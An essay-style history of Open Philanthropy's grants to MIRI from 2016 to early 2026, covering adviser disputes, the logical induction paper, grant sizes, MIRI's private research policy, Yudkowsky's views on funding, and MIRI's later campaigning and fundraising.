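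Wei Dai, who had been studying Christiano's approach, suspected that it looked more promising only because fewer people had criticised it. He estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much public discussion. He also asked how a system that used only reasoning people approved of could compete with one allowed to use any reasoning. Christiano replied that his approach was easier to criticise because he was already writing code for it, and that MIRI would eventually meet many of the same problems; logical induction, for example, could be unreliable in much the same way as machine learning. Dai agreed that concreteness had some value, but still thought it was too early to use Christiano's approach as a reason to value MIRI's work less.

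### The objection about the advisers

When another commenter suggested that machine learning researchers might share a blind spot, Dai looked again at Open Philanthropy's advisers. All four advisers on the 2016 grant either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach to alignment based on it. Open Philanthropy had since given $30 million to OpenAI, where two of the four, Christiano and Amodei, worked. Dai could find no sign that Open Philanthropy had consulted advisers as likely to be critical of OpenAI as these four were of MIRI. He wrote that this did not look good for a funder trying to avoid bias.

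Steinhardt, speaking for himself, answered that he was critical of deep learning, the method OpenAI relied on, but still thought the OpenAI grant was a good idea. He could not think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, who had begun with MIRI's approach and moved away from it. He agreed that the public explanation of the OpenAI grant reflected poorly on Open Philanthropy and that people were right to demand better, but he doubted that adding advisers from MIRI's side would solve the problem.

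Dai named eight other people who knew the work. Three of them had since joined MIRI, and another, Vadim Kosoy, had written one of the papers under review, so a panel drawn from that list would also have been biased. The complaint is also weaker for the MIRI review than for the OpenAI grant, because Christiano was the adviser most favourable to MIRI. Steinhardt did not try to defend the unequal treatment of the two organisations, which is harder to excuse.

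### Logical induction

Open Philanthropy raised its support later in 2017 largely because of logical induction, which none of the outside reviewers had seen in 2016. *Logical Induction* describes a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. Its price is the probability the reasoner assigns to the statement, so 50 cents means 50%. Each day, a slow process proves more theorems, traders buy and sell shares, and the reasoner adjusts its prices.

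The method's only requirement for the prices is that no efficient trader can exploit them without limit. A trader is efficient if a reasonably fast program can work out its strategy. It exploits the prices without limit if its profits grow without bound while it never risks more than a fixed amount.

Suppose the market kept charging 30 cents for "this digit of pi is a 7" as the digits got more distant. A trader could sell shares at that price, pay out $1 on about a tenth of them, and make an average of 20 cents on each. By waiting for old bets to settle before making new ones, the trader could limit the risk and keep earning forever. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents. Now suppose the market charged 60 cents each for "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1". A trader could sell one share of each for $1.20 and owe at most $1, because the program cannot do both. If this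 happened with one program after another, the profits would again have no limit. A single rule produces the two abilities that the earlier papers had obtained separately.

The algorithm constructs such prices by combining the efficient traders, each on a limited budget, into one large firm and searching every day for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. The resulting reasoner also bears on MIRI's other problem, self-reference. It can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without paradox, and it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

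The rule forbids only unlimited profits, so the prices can be badly wrong for any finite length of time. Garrabrant and his four co-authors wrote that the algorithm wastes computing power, does not select which questions to work on, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run. They called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". An adviser who worried in 2016 that a system might be confidently wrong when it had to act could have raised the same worry about this algorithm.

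### One favourable review and $3.75 million

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. The field generally regarded the researcher as outstanding, as did at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's research.

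Open Philanthropy remained sceptical because of the balance of its advisers' opinions, but the review made it more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other work. A funder that makes such bets can accept that most judges expect little if it has good reason to think the minority may be right. A few months earlier, Dewey had pointed out that MIRI's mathematics lacked supporters of this kind, so even one mattered. However, Open Philanthropy did not say how many researchers it had asked, and one enthusiast among twenty would be weaker evidence than one among three.

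Open Philanthropy also had a reason for giving more that was unrelated to the research. It had chosen $500,000 in 2016 partly to avoid seeming to endorse MIRI too strongly, and it worried less about that after making several other grants in the field. It said that it would not generally offer so much to a laboratory because of one good review alone, and that it still gave weight to MIRI's distinctive perspective and early work on alignment.

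The new grant was $1.25 million a year, half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, according to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*. MIRI had to be able to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually paid no more than half of an organisation's budget, so that the organisation would not depend on it too heavily. Lewis conceded his bet, and Shulman had him send the $1,000 to MIRI.

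In early 2018 a philosopher of science who posted on the forum as Dunja asked Open Philanthropy how it had judged the grant. It replied that it had relied largely on the expert's reasoning but did not have permission to share that reasoning or the expert's name. She argued that a panel should have assessed the work, that others should have been able to compete for the money, and that MIRI should have had to meet milestones. Ben Pace answered that the field was too new to have a suitable body of experts, and that the long account of the 2016 grant still gave most of the reasons. He also pointed out that the yearly sum had grown by a factor of two and a half, not seven. Open Philanthropy had tried something like her panel in 2016, and the result was scepticism, which it had now partly set aside. Her complaint about secrecy is stronger, because nobody outside Open Philanthropy could examine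 the argument that had changed its mind.

### Private research and a committee of funders

Outsiders also soon had less of MIRI's research to examine. In November 2018, Soares explained in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) that the institute would by default no longer publish new results, because it feared that some might help others build more powerful AI before anyone could align it. MIRI was then recruiting software engineers for newer lines of research aimed at "deconfusion", its term for finding clear ways to think about a subject that still confuses people. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirmed that the policy covered its research overall.

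Around the same time, Open Philanthropy changed how it decided the size of the grant. A Committee for Effective Altruism Support, made up of staff and trusted outside advisers, set the amount of the February 2019 grant. The members read material from several organisations, discussed how much more money each could use, and voted on how to divide a fixed budget among them, with the option of saving some of it. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes. If four members gave an organisation nothing and a fifth gave it $10 million, it would receive $2 million, whereas a majority vote would give it nothing. Averaging preserved some of the influence that a lone enthusiast had in 2017.

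Open Philanthropy wrote in *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* that it found it hard to decide how much to give these organisations and was not overseeing them as closely as it would ideally like. It added that individual donors sometimes assumed its investigations were deeper than they were. Anyone who assumed the later MIRI grants followed another review like the one in 2016 would have made this mistake.

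In November 2019, Open Philanthropy added money to that year's grant, bringing it to $2,652,500 over two years. In February 2020 it made another two-year grant, of $7,703,750. For both, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and had set the amount by the committee's combined judgement. It did not publish the votes or an explanation of why the amount had nearly tripled in a year.

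Good Ventures paid $6,243,750 of the 2020 grant. The other $1.46 million was to come through Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who had agreed to support Open Philanthropy's grants on long-term risks. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership, but other funders paid instead and MIRI received the same amount, according to an update to its announcement (MIRI 2020). Including the rest of the 2019 grant, MIRI expected $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy. This was about 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021, more than the half that Open Philanthropy had aimed for in 2017. These figures imply a yearly budget of about $7.3 million, compared with about $1.75 million in 2016, although Dewey had thought in 2017 that MIRI was already about the right size.

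| Awarded | Purpose | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2016 | General support, one year | $500,000 |
| October 2017 | General support, three years | $3,750,000 |
| June 2018 | Retraining programme | $150,000 |
| February 2019 | General support, two years | $2,652,500 |
| February 2020 | General support, two years | $7,703,750 |
| Total | | $14,756,250 |

The four general grants total $14,606,250. This excludes grants that only passed through MIRI to AI Impacts, a separate research project. The retraining money paid for stipends and guidance for programmers who wanted to move into work on AI risk.

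### The renewal conditions

In 2016, Open Philanthropy had set stricter conditions for renewing its grant after two years, such as a more easily checked case for Agent Foundations or impressive machine learning results. It made the 2017 grant, which covered three years, before those two years had passed. The favourable review gave Open Philanthropy a stronger case for the mathematics, but outsiders could not check it.

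The 2019 and 2020 grants are harder to reconcile with the conditions. Open Philanthropy cited no results from the machine learning programme for either grant, and it described the case for MIRI as basically unchanged. MIRI's decision to keep new results private had also made its research harder to check. The committee may have known of private work that justified the increases, and Open Philanthropy had only said what it would "probably" need. But these two grants provided about 70% of the money, and Open Philanthropy published no new assessment of MIRI's research with either of them.

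## The end of the grants and MIRI's statements about money, 2020 to 2026

Open Philanthropy's last known grant to MIRI was a two-year grant in February 2020, which would have run out in early 2022. Neither side appears to have explained publicly why no other grant followed. Open Philanthropy may have turned MIRI down, MIRI may not have asked, or the grant may have expired without anyone proposing another.

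### MIRI after the last grant

By 2022, MIRI needed Open Philanthropy's money much less. In 2021, an anonymous donor had given it about $15.6 million in cryptocurrency, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, had given about $4.4 million. Together, the two gifts exceeded Open Philanthropy's total grants to MIRI since 2016. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, so the gifts could pay for about three years of its work.

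MIRI also had less research to pay for. In a funding update in late 2024, it wrote that it had begun to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. Its spending peaked in 2020 and was lowest in 2022. After MIRI (2025) posted a fundraising appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, wrote there about the research push of 2020 and 2021. He described it as an ambitious project with many people, built on a speculative idea. He still thought it had been the right bet, but said it had "resulted in (essentially) nothing". This was his own opinion, and outsiders have little to check it against because MIRI kept new results private by default.

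MIRI wrote in the 2024 update that it had not needed to raise more money for some time, thanks to the support it received in 2020 and 2021 and its smaller research plans. It had held no formal fundraiser since 2019. This makes it plausible that MIRI never asked Open Philanthropy for a renewal, although it could have asked privately without holding a public fundraiser. The same facts could also explain a refusal, because Open Philanthropy's committee considered how much more money an organisation could use, and MIRI had a large new reserve and a shrinking research programme.

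### Good Ventures narrows its giving

A new grant to MIRI became less likely in June 2024, when Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, announced in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024) that Good Ventures would stop funding several smaller areas. These areas, which he did not list, made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking. In replies under the announcement, Moskovitz wrote that people kept reducing his reasons to public relations, when each extra area also took his attention and energy and caused him stress. He said he had deferred to Open Philanthropy for a long time but had disagreed with the results too often to continue.

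Moskovitz was particularly blunt about the rationality community, the movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays and LessWrong. "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore," he wrote, even if supporting it seemed to do good on average. Some critics concluded that MIRI could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money, but they were predicting what Open Philanthropy would do, not describing an application it had rejected. The announcement came more than two years after MIRI's grant would have run out, so it can't explain why Open Philanthropy didn't renew the grant in 2022. At most it explains why MIRI got nothing after the announcement.

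Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in the same discussion that Good Ventures was cutting funding for the kind of work that had attracted other donors, including Buterin and Jaan Tallinn. He gave MIRI as an example and said that Open Philanthropy had at times supported it to great effect. Moskovitz found it hard to believe that these donors would have stayed away without Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz is clearly right about Tallinn, who was a major donor to MIRI by 2011, five years before Open Philanthropy's first grant. But Tallinn's early support also fits Habryka's point that unusual organisations can attract donors whom more conventional ones would not.

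In October 2025 Berger added that Good Ventures would now consider some further areas, including right-of-centre AI policy work and research on whether AI systems could deserve moral concern. He did not mention MIRI or the rationality community.

### From research to campaigning

MIRI had begun to turn to communications and governance in 2023, after concluding that alignment research, its own and other people's, had gone much too slowly to prevent a disaster. It now believed that human extinction was extremely likely unless governments agreed to suspend work on the most advanced AI, and it set out to persuade policymakers and the public of this.

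One team works on how such a suspension could operate, for example how governments could monitor the computer chips that AI developers need. It has drafted an international agreement. Another team handles communications and spent much of 2025 on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. MIRI still supports a small amount of alignment research, but the mathematics that Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016 is no longer its main work.

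### Yudkowsky on what money could buy

While MIRI was cutting back its research, Yudkowsky was saying that more money would do little for the field as a whole. *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021) is the published transcript of an online chat in September 2021, in which he answered questions from invited guests, nearly all of them anonymous. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) Asked about the growth of the AI safety community, he replied that he felt "very grim". He said researchers liked projects they knew would succeed and lead to a paper, which he thought ruled out real research from the start. He said more money "does not obviously help because it just produces more low-quality work".

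Yudkowsky made exceptions for a few people, two of whom had advised Open Philanthropy on the 2016 grant. He said that Paul Christiano's foundational ideas were all wrong, but that Christiano was one of the few people trying to have any, and that with ten more like him "something might go right". He expected Christopher Olah, who studies what goes on inside neural networks, to achieve too little too late, but considered his work a step towards something important. He thought too few people had ideas about the central problem, and asked what others were supposed to do when he himself was not sure what to try.

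He went further the following June in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote that a billion dollars spent on AI safety would produce "mostly noise" and drown out what little progress people were making elsewhere, and that the field could not recognise real progress if it occurred. If he was right, extra money would be wasted and would also do some harm, because papers that only looked like progress would make the rare good one harder to find.

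Yudkowsky also rejected the idea of hiring eminent people from other fields at $5 million each. He argued that such people had usually made their names in fields where they could quickly check their results, as mathematicians can check a proof, and that they might do worse where nobody could tell them whether they were right. He thought they would probably not know where the real difficulties lay, and that funders could not judge their work without him "standing over their shoulders", which he said he lacked the stamina to do. He conceded that very able people, especially those still in their twenties who were interested and had done the reading, were a better bet than a random person.

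Yudkowsky had somewhat more hope, though "not significant hope", for a credible promise to pay large sums afterwards to anyone who had done good work. Funders would then not have to predict who would succeed, but they would still have to recognise success, which he had just said they could not do. Researchers would also need something to live on in the meantime.

Soares had taken a milder position in 2016. Once MIRI had the $3–4 million a year and the reserves he was aiming for, he would have put further money into prizes, which also reward work after it is done. He was estimating how much one small institute could use well, while Yudkowsky's claim was about the entire field. MIRI had passed Soares's figure by 2019.

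### The case for spending more

A guest in the 2021 chat told Yudkowsky that he was underestimating small problems, because people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky answered that he would value small problems as much as the guest did if researchers had decades to work on them, but he thought they had much less time and that the whole problem was much harder. So the dispute was more about how soon dangerous AI would arrive than about money. Someone who expects it in forty years can reasonably pay for a lot of modest research now, even if most of it leads nowhere.

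By Yudkowsky's own account, money would have helped with some experiments, although he did not expect much from them. He had said he had "a few stupid ideas" that he could test in machine learning, but only in a sizeable project staffed by trustworthy people who would keep the results secret, and he knew of nowhere that could run one. Another guest thought that finding five such people did not sound impossible, and that money could buy the computing power. Yudkowsky did not dispute this. He was open to working with Redwood Research, a new alignment organisation, but noted that it had not yet shown that it could build anything like the leading companies' systems.

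Money can also pay for training people. Yudkowsky answered in *AGI Ruin* that he had tried very hard to replace himself and failed. He did not know how to teach the ability he thought mattered most, noticing the deadly problems without someone else pointing them out. His test was whether a person could have written the list in *AGI Ruin* unprompted, and he believed that nobody else had. That is a very demanding standard, and Christiano's career suggests that a lower one would do. Christiano had worked on the result of MIRI's first workshop before he left MIRI's approach, and by 2021 Yudkowsky wanted ten more people like him. Nobody can show that the workshop made Christiano what he became, but fields usually find such people through workshops, fellowships and salaries, which take years to work. The shortage that Yudkowsky saw in 2021 therefore partly reflects how little anyone had spent ten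 years earlier.

All this weakens the complaint that Open Philanthropy spent too little. One of Dewey's critics had wanted Good Ventures to fund every decent AI safety project. If Yudkowsky is right, that policy would have paid mostly for noise. A larger grant in 2020 probably would not have rescued MIRI's research either. MIRI received about $20 million in cryptocurrency the next year and still cut the research back, because the ideas had not worked.

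The complaint is stronger for the years up to 2016, when a lack of money was one reason MIRI did not hire more researchers. Yudkowsky's remarks suggest that Open Philanthropy would have had trouble telling whether a larger grant in those years was wasted, though they do not show that it would have been. The same difficulty applies equally to the favourable review that persuaded Open Philanthropy in 2017 and the unfavourable reviews of 2016.

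### The return to fundraising

MIRI expected to have $16 million in reserve at the end of 2024, enough for just over two years of spending. Its costs had been lower than planned, and its investments had done well in a good year for shares. It called off a planned fundraiser and said it had no urgent need of money. But it also said it did not know how many of the donors who had funded its research would fund a campaign.

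A year later, in December 2025, MIRI launched its first fundraiser in six years (MIRI, 2025). It had spent about $7.1 million that year and expected to have $10 million left. Its median budget for 2026 was about $8 million, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research (mostly on governance) and $2.6 million for running the organisation. Two years of reserves would be $16 million, so MIRI set a target of $6 million to make up the difference. It said that it might hire one or two more people for communications or many more, depending partly on funding.

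Some readers of the appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum wanted to know what earlier donations had paid for. One asked for a list of MIRI's projects and budgets over several years, and suspected that MIRI was withholding most of its work as too dangerous to publish. Sabien replied that there was no such list mainly because MIRI wanted to be free to try many odd things, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one, rather than because of secrecy. He said MIRI was looking for donors who accepted this, and that those who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give it less money. When the reader asked which projects had succeeded, Sabien named the Agent Foundations work and the book. He admitted that his answer gave outsiders little help in judging what MIRI would do next.

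His answer is a fairly good description of the bet Open Philanthropy made in 2017. But Open Philanthropy had talked with MIRI for years and could hire experts to read its work. Someone deciding whether to give $500 can do neither, so the reader's questions were reasonable.

The fundraiser had brought in about $515,000 by Christmas. It brought in another $1.29 million in the last week of the year, including $582,000 on 31 December. About 350 donors gave a total of $1.8 million, and more than half of them had not given before. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mainly Tallinn's money, added $1.6 million in matching funds. The total of $3.4 million was a record for a MIRI fundraiser, but only 57% of the target. MIRI said the fall in cryptocurrency prices in late 2025 may have been one reason for the shortfall, since donors who hold cryptocurrency had often supported it in boom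 years.

### Campaign money and the earlier claim

MIRI's shortage of money was compatible with the view of Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, who had said for years that money was not the problem. He had argued that money could not buy good alignment research, because too few people could do it and funders could not recognise it. A campaign needs writers, policy specialists and people to deal with journalists, and an employer can find such people and tell fairly soon whether they are any good. But it is still hard to tell whether a campaign is succeeding. MIRI can count copies sold and interviews given, and it reported that members of Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking. It also wrote that it was too early to assess the book's effect with confidence, and that it remained to be seen how far any of this would lead to action.

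MIRI's campaign conflicts more with Yudkowsky's 2021 remarks about campaigns. When a guest in the chat proposed making the public afraid of AI research to slow it down, he asked what a delay of three months or two years would be for, "if we all die at the end". The guest pointed out that public hostility had held back human genetic modification for much longer than three months. Yudkowsky replied that nobody had steered that hostility, which had blocked good uses along with bad ones and driven the science abroad. He added that fear of AI might lead officials to decide their own country had to build it first. He had once written fiction about a world that shut down progress in computing, but in the chat he said "Earth was never going to go down that route".

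MIRI now asks governments for something close to that. Its plan answers one of his objections, because a lasting international halt would gain far more than a few months. MIRI also pointed out in 2024 that the danger had received much more scientific and popular attention in the previous two years, which makes a halt easier to imagine than it was in 2021. But the risk that frightened governments will race one another applies to MIRI's campaign as much as to the one he rejected. MIRI needed money because it had changed its mind about whether the public and governments could be part of the solution.

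### Moskovitz's gift

According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million in January to complete the fundraiser's target, and Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards. MIRI said that its reserves had roughly tripled and that it could hire with much more confidence. If MIRI began the year with the $10 million it had expected, plus the proceeds of the fundraiser, the two gifts brought its reserves to about $26 million, enough for a little over three years at its median budget for 2026.

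Moskovitz's gift was larger than any grant MIRI had received from Open Philanthropy, and about two-thirds the size of all those grants combined. MIRI thanked him by name and did not mention Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy was by then called. That suggests a personal gift, but he may have given through a foundation or fund that MIRI had no reason to mention, as wealthy donors often do. MIRI did not say why he gave or whether he attached any conditions.

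Less than two years earlier, Moskovitz had said that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the community around Yudkowsky's writings. In 2024 he had objected to answering for grants that other people chose, and had written that he did not sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgement. He had also said that AI safety deserved more of his and Tuna's attention. A donation that he chose himself, to an organisation that now campaigned on AI risk, would fit those views, so he may not have changed his mind. Alternatively, he may have come to think better of MIRI, or to think that its campaign was worth more than its mathematics had been.
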